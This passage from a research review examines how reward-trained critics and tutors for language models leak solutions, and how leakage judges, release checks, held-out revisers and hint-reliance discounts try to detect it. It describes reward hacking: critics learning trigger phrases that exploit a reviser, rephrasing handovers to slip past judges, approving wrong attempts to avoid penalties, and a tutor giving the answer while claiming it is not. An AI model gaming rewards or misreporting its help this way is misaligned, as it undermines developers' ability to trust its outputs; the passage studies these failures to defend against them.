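A judge has to distinguish acceptable help from a leak, which is often hard. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines five levels of disclosure, and whether a reply counts as a leak depends on the level chosen for that moment. The invented critiques below apply these levels to the two-pump problem, where the solver wrongly averaged the rates in step 3.

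| What the level allows | Critique |
|---|---|
| Asking for the next step of reasoning | "Explain why you averaged the rates in step 3." |
| Pointing out a subgoal or distinction | "Step 3 is wrong: averaging treats the pumps as if they took turns." |
| Stating a concept without applying it | "When machines run at the same time, their rates add up." |
| Naming a procedure, with the work left to the learner | "Replace the average in step 3 with a sum." |
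| Giving a worked answer | "40 + 80 = 120, and 240 / 120 = 2 hours." |

A competent reviser would probably get the right answer from any of the last four. The fourth is a dictated fix, but the third gives the reviser almost as much information. The handover gate in *The Assistance Dilemma* would probably pass both, because its judge lets a tutor name a method once the student has made an attempt. The gate would probably reject "Add the two hourly rates, then divide 240 by the sum", because that leaves only arithmetic to do. But the solver's step 4 already divides 240 by the rate, so the extra clause adds no new information.

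Chang and colleagues use a looser test. They count a hint as a partial leak if it is so specific that the student only has to verify it, and they may accept a direct explanation if the student is still stuck after several tries. This test suits a judge that reads a whole conversation, but a judge that reads a single critique has no later turns to consider.

A strict line produces false rejections, which will tend to fall on the most useful diagnoses because a critique that identifies the exact misconception is closer to giving the fix than one that says "check your reasoning". Suppose a vague critique earns 0.15, because the reviser sometimes succeeds on a second try, and the judge never flags it. If a penalty of 1.3 is subtracted from the reward, a precise diagnosis earns less than the vague critique once the judge wrongly flags more than 15% of precise diagnoses. If a penalty of 0.2 replaces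 the reward, that threshold rises to 36%. A smaller penalty does less damage when the judge is wrong, which is another advantage of replacing the reward.

### How far judges agree with people

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) flags replies that contain the digits of the final answer, then uses a judge model to decide whether they are leaks. The judge's agreement with two human annotators on tutors' replies was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That figure comes from only 30 examples, and the researchers had revised the judge's prompt until agreement was high. The digit search would also miss most dictated fixes, so they would never reach the judge.

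Chang and colleagues compared their reward model with experienced teachers on 300 pairs of conversations. The model and the teachers preferred the same conversation in 82% of pairs, including 94% of clear cases and 69% of close ones. These were overall preferences, so they provide little evidence about leaks in particular.

Kadir's comparison concerns leaks directly, and its result is much worse. Three people and a panel of three Gemini models rated the same 240 tutor replies. On the 236 replies with a clear human majority, the panel's majority almost never flagged a reply that people had accepted, but it caught only about 5 of the 48 leaks (10%) that people had marked. With a judge like this, the example above would need a subtracted penalty of about 6.5. Agreement between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 (kappa), so their ratings are an uncertain standard, and Kadir treats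 the comparison as exploratory.

Judges also disagree with one another. In another of Kadir's tests, the three Gemini models rated the same 480 conversations and flagged 275, 41 and 16 of them. The same problem makes leak rates hard to compare between studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 29% of conversations, but *The Assistance Dilemma* found leaks in 93%, using a different judge, stricter rules and a different tutor prompt. It also tested a tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained to avoid leaks, and found leaks in 83% of its conversations.

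One published conversation shows how a leak can be mistaken for good teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present it as an example of a tutor, trained at λ = 0.75, that guides a student without giving the answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. The tutor tells the student that the original number must be 9², and the student works out 81. The tutor then says that the answer is 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for the answer. 81 is also the wrong answer, because it is the original number and its square is 6,561.

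### Checks at release

A developer can also use a judge after training to check each reply before the reader sees it. Kadir built such a system for tutors. A rule-based checker looks for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and signs of encoded text. An optional second checker, a model, reads the whole conversation and the reference solution. If a reply fails, the student receives a prewritten message instead.

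He ran several versions on the same 599 replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. A panel of three models counted the leaks and rated helpfulness from 1 to 2.

| Check | Replies replaced | Flagged by most of the panel | Flagged by at least one model | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Rules only | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.39 |
| Rules and model | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Strict version | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |

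The strict version removed every leak that the panel's majority had flagged, but it did so by replacing 97% of the replies with prewritten messages. Adding the model to the rules made no reliable difference.

Kadir also tested the combined system on 480 conversations in which simulated students tried to extract the answer. Flagged conversations fell from 42 to 8. Seven of the eight were leaks the system had missed, and one appeared only after a fallback message. Half of the remaining leaks came from one technique, in which the student repeatedly halves the range the answer could lie in.

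The checker's history shows the risk of training against a fixed set of rules. After Kadir revised the rules to fit 200 test cases, they classified every case correctly. On 200 new cases that encoded the answer in different ways, the rules caught none of the 100 leaks, while the model-based check caught 83. Kadir wrote the new cases by hand, but reinforcement learning would search for similar gaps automatically.

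The critic's weights no longer change at release, so a check at that stage can't teach the critic to get leaks past the judge. But it also can't turn a critic that hands over solutions into one that diagnoses errors. Suppose 90% of a critic's critiques are handovers and the rest are diagnoses, and the judge again catches 60% of the handovers and wrongly flags 10% of the diagnoses. Of every 100 critiques, 36 handovers and 9 diagnoses get through, so 80% of the critiques the reviser receives are still handovers. Asking the critic to try again after each rejection would produce the same mixture.

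### From tutors to critics

Like CTRL's reviser, the student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiments is a frozen model that sees the help before it answers. Their main finding, that rewarding solver success greatly increases leaks and adding a penalty reduces them, therefore probably holds for critics too. Xia and colleagues already use a similar penalty when training a hinter, which receives a fixed penalty for an invalid hint.

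The penalty weight that worked for tutors doesn't carry over to critics. A weight of 0.5 was enough when a leak was worth perhaps 0.15 more than guidance. If a critic sees the reference solution and writes for a reviser that is bad at repairs, that difference could be several times larger. A tutor can also start with a small hint and give a larger one if the first fails, but CTRL's critic can't. A rule that forbids specific help is therefore likely to reduce accuracy more for CTRL's reviser than for a tutor's student.

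The judge's rules need changing as well. *The Assistance Dilemma* allows a tutor to name the method after the student's first attempt. A critic always writes after an attempt, so this rule would never stop it from naming the method, and many dictated fixes would pass. Other rules concern good teaching habits, such as letting the student do most of the talking, and are irrelevant to a model that reads one critique. Plain leaks should be easier to catch, though, because a critique is much shorter than a conversation and the judge can compare it with the solver's attempt and the reference solution.

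Critics can also avoid a leak penalty by approving the attempt, an option tutors mostly lack. Even without such a penalty, Xi and colleagues found in preliminary experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that a critic trained on the success of revisions became too conservative and encouraged the solver to keep its answers. Approval reveals no solution, so a leakage judge would have no reason to flag it. Approving a wrong attempt gets zero reward, but diagnosing it gets a negative reward on average if the subtracted penalty is 1.3 and the judge wrongly flags more than 27% of diagnoses. A developer who adds a leak penalty should therefore also reward the critic for a correct verdict, as Xi and colleagues do.

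## Held-out revisers and tests with the critique removed

A leakage judge rates the wording of a critique, so a critic can evade it by rephrasing the solution it hands over. A developer can instead test the critique's effect by giving it to a different reviser, or by removing it and measuring how much of the reviser's success remains.

### What a new reviser can reveal

A held-out reviser, a model that took no part in the critic's training, is useful because a critic may learn to exploit the habits of the reviser it trained with. Suppose that reviser responds to "Check the units" by dropping its method and starting afresh, which often works. Training would then favour "Check the units" as a critique of almost any wrong attempt. In the two-pump problem the units are fine, and the solver's mistake was to average the two rates. A held-out reviser without this habit would check the units, find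 nothing wrong and answer 4 hours again. The critic's success rate would fall sharply, and the developer would learn that the phrase had prompted a restart without identifying the error.

Testing with a held-out reviser can't detect a critique that plainly states the correct answer, because any reviser can copy "The tank fills in 2 hours". It will rarely detect a dictated fix either. Critiques that hand over solutions should work better with new revisers than diagnoses do, since models probably differ more in how well they repair an attempt than in how well they copy.

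The table uses the same invented critic as before, which can solve 60% of the failed problems and locate 70% of the errors. The weaker reviser is assumed to copy a solution correctly 90% of the time and repair a diagnosed error 20% of the time. The assumed rates are 95% and 50% for the training reviser, and 98% and 80% for the stronger reviser.

| What the critic writes (invented numbers) | Weaker reviser | Training reviser | Stronger reviser |
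|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Diagnoses | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| A trigger phrase | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With the weaker reviser, the diagnoses do almost as badly as the trigger phrase, so a developer who tested with only that reviser could mistake good diagnoses for a private code. The stronger reviser's scores distinguish the two. The handovers score about the same with every reviser, so a gain that barely changes across revisers of very different ability is weak evidence that the critic is handing over solutions.

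For this comparison to work, every reviser has to receive the same failed attempts. The developer also has to subtract what each reviser achieves on those attempts without a critique, because a stronger model will solve some of them by itself.

A critic may do worse with a new reviser because it was usefully tailored to the old one. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for one model, called the actor, on tasks that have no automatic checker. The critic earns credit only when its feedback identifies a real weakness, the actor follows it, and the targeted aspect of the response improves. The argument is that a critique may look good and still ask for something the actor can't do, while a better final response doesn't establish that the critique caused the improvement. As the actor gets better, the method retrains the critic to match. Such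 a critic might explain one step at length because its actor often gets that step wrong, and a different actor would gain less from the explanation. Testing with a held-out reviser would penalise this tailoring along with trigger phrases. The three conditions come closer to rewarding a diagnosis than a solver-success reward does, although a critic could meet them all by naming a real weakness and then dictating the fix.

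A developer could also train the critic with several revisers and draw one at random for each critique. A phrase that works on only one of five revisers would then earn about a fifth as much. But the choice of revisers affects the incentive to hand over solutions. With one of each kind from the table, diagnoses earn 0.35 on average and handovers earn 0.57. If a second weak reviser replaces the strong one, diagnoses fall to 0.21 and handovers only to 0.55. CTRL and Critique-RL each trained the critic with a single frozen reviser. ECHO's critic worked with an agent that was also learning. A phrase that depended on a temporary habit of the agent would have stopped working when the habit changed, but the critic could then have learned a new phrase.

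### CTRL's critic with GPT-4o

Developers can use held-out revisers whose weights they can't see, because the test requires only the reviser's outputs. Xie and colleagues tested CTRL's critic with GPT-4o as both solver and reviser. The table shows pass rates in per cent, averaged over five random seeds, on CodeContests, LiveCodeBench, and MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Solver and reviser | First attempt | After untrained critic | After trained critic |
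|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 |

On CodeContests, the trained critic beat the untrained one by 3.4 points with Qwen2.5-Coder, the reviser it was trained with, and by 2.8 points with GPT-4o, so most of what it learned there wasn't specific to Qwen2.5-Coder. On MBPP+, training the critic helped both revisers by about one point. On LiveCodeBench, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 1.1 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 2.0. The critic may have learned something there that suits only Qwen2.5-Coder, or GPT-4o's own fixes may have been better than the ones the critic suggested.

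Extra tries don't explain the CodeContests gain. After five rounds of critique and revision, GPT-4o reached 25.45% with the trained critic. With its own critiques it ended at 20.61%, where it began, because it repaired 3.39% of the programs and broke the same share.

These results are good evidence that the critic's text helps, but they don't settle whether the critic diagnoses errors. Of the 2.8 points that training added for GPT-4o on CodeContests, about 1.3 came from breaking fewer correct programs, which the critic can achieve with a correct verdict and no explanation. The rest came from extra repairs, as GPT-4o repaired 6.3% of its wrong programs with the trained critic and 4.4% with the untrained one. The critic could have produced this small difference by locating a few more errors or by dictating a few better algorithms. The union-find plan that the published critique proposed for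 the circular array would be as useful to GPT-4o as to Qwen2.5-Coder.

The critic's base model is much weaker than GPT-4o, so it would have had few complete solutions to hand over unless training had made it a better solver. This favours diagnosis, but Xie and colleagues' comparison of revised programs with the originals points the other way. Qwen2.5-Coder's new programs had a mean similarity to its old ones of 0.313 after the trained critic's critiques, against 0.482 after Qwen2.5-Coder's own critiques, on a scale where 1 means identical code apart from variable names. A dictated algorithm would produce such large changes, but so could a correct diagnosis of an unworkable approach. The researchers attribute the changes to the critic's tendency to recommend major restructuring.

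GPT-4o also wrote the first attempts in this test, so the two revisers worked on different failures. A more informative experiment would give both revisers the same wrong programs and give GPT-4o only the analysis from each critique, without the suggestions.

Xi and colleagues report that their critic can also help stronger solvers. To test whether the gains came from lucky second tries, they trained a solver directly by reinforcement learning and took the majority of its twelve answers to each problem. A single round of attempt, critique and revision with the frozen solver did better than this majority vote. But the critic had received training that the frozen solver had not, so it may have contributed better solutions as well as better diagnoses.

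### Taking the critique away

A developer can also keep the reviser and remove the critique. In the simplest version, the baseline described earlier, the solver tries again without feedback. Li and colleagues ran this control for ECHO at early, intermediate and late stages of training, giving the agent the same budget for generating text with and without a critique. On WebShop and SciWorld, second attempts gained more reward with a critique at every stage, and the advantage was larger late in training. This rules out luck as the main explanation, but the result would have been the same whether the critic diagnosed errors or dictated actions.

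Hint reliance, another version of this test, measures how probable the reviser's successful attempt would have been without the help. Xia and colleagues included it in the reward for the hinter in their system, HiLL. HiLL doesn't train a critic, but it rewards its hinter in a similar way.

### How HiLL scores a hint

HiLL trains a solver and a hinter together. The solver was Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-7B, and the hinter started as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When the solver fails all eight attempts at a problem, the hinter is given a failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four candidate hints.

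1. A hint is invalid if it breaks the required format, makes the solver's input too long, or leaks the final answer or a key intermediate calculation. An invalid hint gets a reward of −0.2.
2. The solver tries the problem eight more times under each valid hint, and the hint gets the reward R defined below.
3. The four rewards form a GRPO group that updates the hinter. If the best hint has a positive reward, its eight attempts replace the eight failures, and the solver trains on them with the hint in view.

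The reward for a valid hint is

R = m(p_h) × exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / T), with m(p_h) = 1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸.

Here p_h is the share of the eight attempts that succeed under the hint, and m(p_h) is the chance of a mixed group, from the earlier formula. The second factor is a discount for hint reliance. HiLL divides the reliance of each correct attempt by the attempt's length in tokens, and ρ̂ is the average of the results. The temperature T, set to 0.3, controls how steep the discount is. A hint with no reliance keeps its whole reward, and HiLL gives no bonus for negative reliance.

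The justification for the discount is the bound introduced earlier. If ρ is the average reliance before the division by length, and p is the success rate without the hint, then

p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ).

The proof uses the two parts of ρ described earlier. With or without the hint, the probability of a given correct attempt is the success rate times that attempt's share of all correct attempts, so its log-ratio is log(p_h / p) plus the log-ratio of the two shares. Averaged over the correct attempts the solver writes with the hint, the second part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and can't be negative. So ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives the bound.

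The bound can be higher for a less effective hint. Suppose a solver succeeds 12.5% of the time with a vague hint and a reliance of 0.1. It must then succeed at least 11.3% of the time without the hint. With an explicit hint, it might succeed 37.5% of the time with a reliance of 2, but the lower bound on its success without the hint would be only 5.1%.

### A segment on the x-axis

One of Xia and colleagues' published examples shows the purpose of the discount. A segment AB of length 1 slides along the x-axis. One line joins (0, 1) to A, another joins (1, 2) to B, and the task is to find the path their intersection traces.

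With the discount, the hinter wrote an 18-word hint that suggested expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter a and then eliminating a. The solver succeeded on one attempt in eight. Without the discount, the hint was 108 words long. It set A at (a, 0) and B at (a + 1, 0), and told the solver to write the equations of both lines and find where they meet as a function of a. The solver then succeeded on three attempts in eight.

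Before any discount, the two hints score

short hint: m(1/8) = 1 − (1/8)⁸ − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66

long hint: m(3/8) = 1 − (3/8)⁸ − (5/8)⁸ ≈ 0.98.

The more explicit hint therefore scores much higher if the reward counts only mixed outcomes. It doesn't state the answer, and a judge might well accept it, but it chooses the coordinates and turns a moving figure into two equations, which is probably the step the solver was missing.

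The discount reverses the order if the long hint's ρ̂ exceeds the short hint's by more than about 0.12 per token. Xia and colleagues don't report reliance for individual hints, so we don't know whether the order would reverse for this pair. The hints also came from separate training runs, so the solvers behind the two success rates may differ slightly in ability.

### What the discount changed

Xia and colleagues trained a version of HiLL without the discount, so it rewarded hints only for mixed outcomes. They tested each solver without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and two that cover other subjects, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

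| Solver and subject | Before training | GRPO without hints | Hints, no discount | Hints with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, other subjects | 22.5 | 33.1 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 46.7 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 51.0 |

The discount contributed between a third and a half of HiLL's gain over ordinary GRPO. Hints without it still helped, so solvers can learn something from hints that give away much of the solution. The discount improved results in all four rows, but only by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Xia and colleagues reported each run's most accurate checkpoint, which tends to inflate every method's results slightly.

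The hints changed more clearly. Reliance climbed steadily during training without the discount, as expected if the hinter was learning to do more of the solver's work, but stayed low with it. The discounted hints were also shorter and contained fewer mathematical expressions for both solvers. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can push feedback away from handovers without a judge, because the discount doesn't depend on the hint's wording.

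When Xia and colleagues made the discount steeper by lowering T, the solver relied less on the hints, but the hints rescued fewer of the groups in which every attempt had failed. All three values of T that the researchers tried gave better accuracy than no discount.

Each training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.6 times as long for Qwen2.5-7B. When the solver fails a problem eight times, it makes eight more attempts with each of four hints, or 32 extra attempts. The weaker solver fails all eight initial attempts on more problems, so it makes these extra attempts more often.

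### Where hint reliance misleads

High reliance doesn't always indicate a handover. Since ρ is at least log(p_h / p), any help that raises a solver's success rate from 0.1% to 50% has a reliance of at least 6.2, whether it is an excellent diagnosis or a leaked answer. HiLL works on problems that the solver has failed eight times in a row, where any effective help will raise reliance. Subtracting log(p_h / p) would remove this effect and leave only the difference in how the correct attempts look, but a developer would need thousands of unaided attempts to estimate a success rate as low as 0.1%.

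Dividing reliance by the solution's length makes the problem much smaller. Over a solution of 500 tokens, a reliance of 6.2 becomes 0.012 per token, and the hint keeps 96% of its reward. Xia and colleagues introduced the division to stop long attempts from dominating the measure, but the bound holds only for the undivided figure. With a reliance of 0.1 per token, a hint loses just 28% of its reward. Over 500 tokens, though, that reliance adds up to 50, and the guaranteed minimum for the solver's success without the hint is exp(−50), which is practically zero. The discount in HiLL is therefore a way of ranking hints and no longer sets a useful minimum for unaided success.

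Averaging reliance over tokens can also hide a leaked answer. Suppose a solver that sees the answer in the hint writes 500 tokens of its usual working and changes only the final number, which it would have written less than 1% of the time without the hint. That one token adds about 5 to the total reliance but only 0.01 to the average, so the hint keeps 97% of its reward. This is why HiLL needs a separate rule against leaked answers, and that rule has the same weaknesses as any leakage judge.

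Measured reliance depends on wording as well as substance. Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" raised reliance, because the solver then wrote things like "Given the hint", which it would hardly ever write otherwise. They now append the hint to the problem with no introduction. This is harder to do with a critique, since a reviser will naturally answer it with "You are right, step 3 is wrong". A good diagnosis could then look like heavy reliance just because the reviser acknowledged it.

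To apply the measure to a critic, a developer would score the revision with and without the critique, keeping the problem and the first attempt in both cases. Models often repeat what they have already written, so the first attempt probably makes a corrected answer much less likely without the critique. All useful critiques would then have high reliance, so comparing critiques of the same attempt would be more informative than any single value.

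The developer must also be able to read the probabilities the solver assigns to an existing text under two different prompts. This is easy with an open-weight model such as Qwen2.5-Coder and often impossible with a model available only through an API. A developer may therefore be able to test GPT-4o as a held-out reviser but not measure how much it relied on the critique.

### Solvers that learn from leaked answers

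A frozen reviser, like the one in CTRL, retains nothing from a critique once it is removed. When the solver is also trained, a developer can test it without critiques to see whether it learned anything from them.

In a preliminary experiment in *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed the solver, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the correct answer to each training problem while it worked on that problem. Training accuracy rose sharply, but test accuracy was no better than with ordinary GRPO, because the solver had learned to use the answer rather than find it. HiLL's undiscounted hints did better, presumably because they left the solver some of the reasoning to do.

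To prevent leaks, LANPO hides both the answer and whether the attempt was correct. The model acts as its own critic by checking one of its earlier attempts step by step, then writes a new solution. The design doesn't require a diagnosis, though, because the model can ignore the old attempt and solve the problem again.

On four mathematics benchmarks, without any feedback, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3% after LANPO training, compared with 42.8% after GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 64.0% after LANPO and 62.3% after GRPO. When the LANPO-trained models could review their own first answers, their averages rose to 45.8% and 67.8%. Models trained with GRPO alone also improved with review, to 44.1% and 64.9%, so part of the benefit of reviewing doesn't depend on LANPO's training.

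Li and colleagues also gave the LANPO solver worked solutions to other problems, which can't leak the answer to the current one. The solver often dismissed them as irrelevant and started from scratch. Accuracy improved once the researchers kept only closely related problems and replaced the solutions with summaries of general principles.

### Learning with the critique removed

In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and its solver together and addressed reliance on critiques from the solver's side. Both roles share the weights of one Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. When an attempt fails, the critic writes a critique, and the solver tries again, seeing only the problem and the critique. The critic's reward is 1 if this attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it is the change in the solver's score, which matters only in tasks that give partial credit.

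Before the solver learns from the successful attempt, ICRL deletes the critique from the prompt. It then gives each token of the attempt a weight:

w = (probability of the token without the critique) / (probability of the token with the critique).

Suppose the critique of the two-pump problem is "The tank fills in 2 hours", and the solver writes some working followed by the answer. If the solver gives the token "2" a probability of 0.95 with the critique and 0.05 without it, the token's weight is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the solver learns very little from writing it. A token with a probability of 0.90 with the critique and 0.85 without it gets a weight of 0.94 and counts almost fully. A cap keeps tokens that are much more likely without the critique from getting very large weights.

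The hint reliance ρ of an attempt is minus the sum of the logarithms of these weights, so their product is exp(−ρ). HiLL uses this single number to reward the hinter, while ICRL uses the individual token weights to train the solver. Using individual weights avoids the dilution described above, since a copied answer gets a low weight no matter how much ordinary working surrounds it.

The table gives average scores in per cent. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that also trains on critique-guided attempts; here the model criticises itself. The agent tasks include ALFWorld (a simulated household), WebShop and four sets of questions that require several searches.

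| Model and tasks | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | 52.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 68.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

Critique-GRPO produced most of the improvement over GRPO, and ICRL added one to two points. That margin can't all be attributed to the weights, because ICRL also trains the critic and computes separate advantages for the two roles. Some benchmarks are also small, and on one of them, the 2023 AMC competition, Critique-GRPO did better than ICRL.

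ICRL keeps the solver from learning to depend on handovers, but it doesn't discourage the critic from writing them. If the critique states the answer and the solver copies it, the critic still earns a reward of 1. The copied token is weighted so that the solver's training ignores it, which wastes the training example. Applying HiLL's discount to the critic's reward would fix this, but it would also bring in the discount's problems with hard questions and wording. One safeguard is that Lin and colleagues' critic never sees a reference solution and shares its weights with the solver, so it can't be much better at solving the problems.

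### Reference solutions against step-by-step feedback

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, asked which kind of help leaves the most behind. They used self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it would give with extra help in view. The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, first writes an attempt with only the problem in view. The same model, with its original weights, then reads the attempt with the help added to its prompt. For each token, the advantage is

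log-probability with the help − log-probability without the help.

This is hint reliance computed for each token, but on an attempt the solver wrote without help. A positive value means the help makes the token more likely, so training reinforces it. A negative value means the solver should avoid the token.

Kara and Ersoy compared three conditions. In the first, ordinary GRPO, the solver got no help. In the second, it got a reference solution. In the third, it got feedback that followed its own steps, written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that they did not train. They trained on 282 problems and tested on 30 others, giving the solver twelve attempts at each without help.

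| Help during training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of twelve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-by-step feedback | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The step-by-step feedback did best on every measure, but it beat the reference solution by only four problems out of 30 when scored by majority answer, and by one on the loosest measure. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint separately for each method and measure, so the results probably overstate what a developer would get from a single trained model.

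The advantages suggest why the reference solution was less useful. In one example where the solver's attempt was entirely correct, the reference solution still produced negative advantages almost everywhere because its wording and route differed from the solver's. The step-by-step feedback produced positive advantages throughout. In an attempt with one wrong step, the feedback produced a sharp cluster of negative advantages near the error and reinforced the steps before it. This is close to what a developer would want from a diagnosis, even though nobody had labelled the steps.

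But when an attempt had a wrong answer, the feedback contained a full solution as well as a diagnosis. QwQ-32B had the reference solution and was prompted to name the earliest wrong step, copy the correct steps before it, write the corrected step, and continue to the final answer. The experiment therefore compared two ways of handing over a solution. One kept to the solver's own notation and route, and that closer match may account for the difference.

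Kara and Ersoy excluded problems that the small solver couldn't handle, partly so that the critic wouldn't hand over a full solution every time. Even so, when one attempt ran out of room after a poor start, the critic wrote a complete alternative solution, and the advantages looked like those from the reference.

The method also puts briefer feedback at a disadvantage. When the critic said that a correct attempt was correct without copying it out, the advantages on the correct steps turned negative. When it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the advantages on that step became mostly positive, so training would have reinforced the error. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the model tends to continue any text it has seen in its prompt, so the feedback has to contain the right words to make them likely. Under self-distillation, a critique that located the error and left the repair to the solver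 would probably teach less than a rewrite that made the repair in the solver's own style. A solver that succeeds without the critique may therefore have learned from a solution the critic handed over.

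## What critics learn when the limits fail

CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the critic obeys. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the trained critic handed over a solution, and neither do Xi and colleagues for Critique-RL or Tang and colleagues for RefCritic. The evidence about what these critics learned is therefore indirect, and consists of a few published critiques, measurements of the revised answers, and ratings of critiques by people and models.

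### Three critiques from CTRL

Xie and colleagues published three critiques by the trained critic, each with the problem and the solver's program but without the revision.

The first is the circular-array critique described earlier. A valid array exists unless exactly one pair of neighbours must be unequal, because the equal pairs around the rest of the circle would then force those two numbers to be equal. The solver's program fills in the values in order and appears to overwrite the first one when the loop returns to it, so its final check on the last pair can't fail. The critique points to the place where the circle closes, but it warns that the final check might fail, which is nearly the reverse of the problem. The union-find plan that follows is correct despite the poor diagnosis.

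The second critique concerns a program that should count a binary string's substrings that contain at most k 0s or at most k 1s. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both. For the string "10" with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The reviser only has to subtract the substrings that the program counted twice. The critique mentions this overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program misses some substrings. It then tells the reviser to use nested loops instead, which go through every substring, count its 0s and 1s, and keep a tally.

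This dictated fix gives the right answer, but slowly. A string of 1,000 characters has about 500,000 substrings, and checking each one separately means reading about 167 million characters. The solver's program reads through the string only a few times. The published problem gives no limit on the string's length, so the slow method may have been fast enough to pass.

The third critique is mostly a diagnosis. The task is to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The program also requires even positions to hold even numbers, so it wrongly rejects the list [3, 1], where position 0 holds 3 and position 1 holds 1. The critique explains this misreading and suggests checking the numbers at odd positions directly, which only restates the task. But the problem is so small that once the reviser knows which condition it misread, it has almost nothing left to work out.

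Two of the three critiques therefore dictate a new algorithm, and both concern the harder problems. Three examples chosen by the researchers can't show how common this is. In a fourth example, which Xie and colleagues use to introduce their method, the critique found that a program incorrectly accessed its heap (a data structure that keeps the smallest or largest item at hand), and the critique also suggested specific improvements. The reviser then replaced the min-heap with a max-heap. The example doesn't show whether the reviser needed the suggestions or only the diagnosis.

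### Larger changes and slower programs

If the critic often dictates new algorithms, the revised programs should look unlike the first attempts, and they do. The similarity score between the two was 0.313 with the trained critic and 0.482 with self-critique. Xie and colleagues computed these scores by standardizing the variable names and formatting in both programs, then measuring the proportion of characters that matched. They suggest that the larger changes may explain the higher pass rate.

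The comparison doesn't include the similarity between two independent attempts at the same problem, which would be a useful baseline. If that similarity were also about 0.3, the revised programs would be no closer to the first attempts than new attempts would be. If it were 0.1, that would mean the reviser was still keeping part of its earlier work.

The revised programs were also slower. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench with Qwen2.5-Coder as solver and reviser. The last column is the remainder, assuming a program that times out doesn't pass.

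| Programs | Passed | Timed out | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 30.54% | 10.54% | 58.92% |
| After critiques from GPT-4o | 32.32% | 8.93% | 58.75% |
| After critiques from CTRL's critic | 33.21% | 16.61% | 50.18% |

With CTRL's critic, the share of programs that passed rose by only 2.7 percentage points, while the share that timed out rose by 6.1. Other failures, such as wrong answers, fell by 8.7 points. The percentages fit a total of 560 programs, which would be 112 problems run with five random seeds. In that case, there were 15 more passes and 34 more timeouts with the critic.

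Xie and colleagues say that the critic leads to more comprehensive solutions, which may take longer to run, and that the quality of the solutions is guaranteed. The second claim is too strong, because a program that times out has failed. Another explanation for the timeouts is that the critic often recommends exhaustive search, as it did for the substring problem. Trying every possibility is easy to program correctly but slow. The reward would allow this habit to develop, because a timeout and a wrong answer both score zero. Turning a wrong program into a slow one therefore doesn't lower the critic's reward, and it raises the reward whenever the test inputs are small enough for the slow program to finish in time. However, some of the timeouts may come from infinite loops or other mistakes, and the researchers don't break them down by cause.

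The sample critiques, similarity scores and timeouts all fit the idea that CTRL's critic learned to prescribe new solutions, but this is an inference. Even if it is right, the solver-success reward may not be the cause. In the supervised stage, the critic imitated critiques that asked for a fresh start whenever a program failed every test, so it may have learned to recommend restarts before reinforcement learning began. Measuring similarity and timeouts for the critic right after the supervised stage would help separate the two causes. Xie and colleagues tested that version's pass rate but don't report its similarity scores or timeouts.

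### Critics that approve too much or change too much

A critic can also earn reward by encouraging or discouraging changes in general, without finding out whether a particular attempt is wrong. Xi and colleagues observed this in preliminary experiments on GSM8K with critics based on Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the reviser to follow critiques faithfully, then kept its weights fixed. The critics all started from the same supervised training, and each then learned from one of the three rewards compared earlier.

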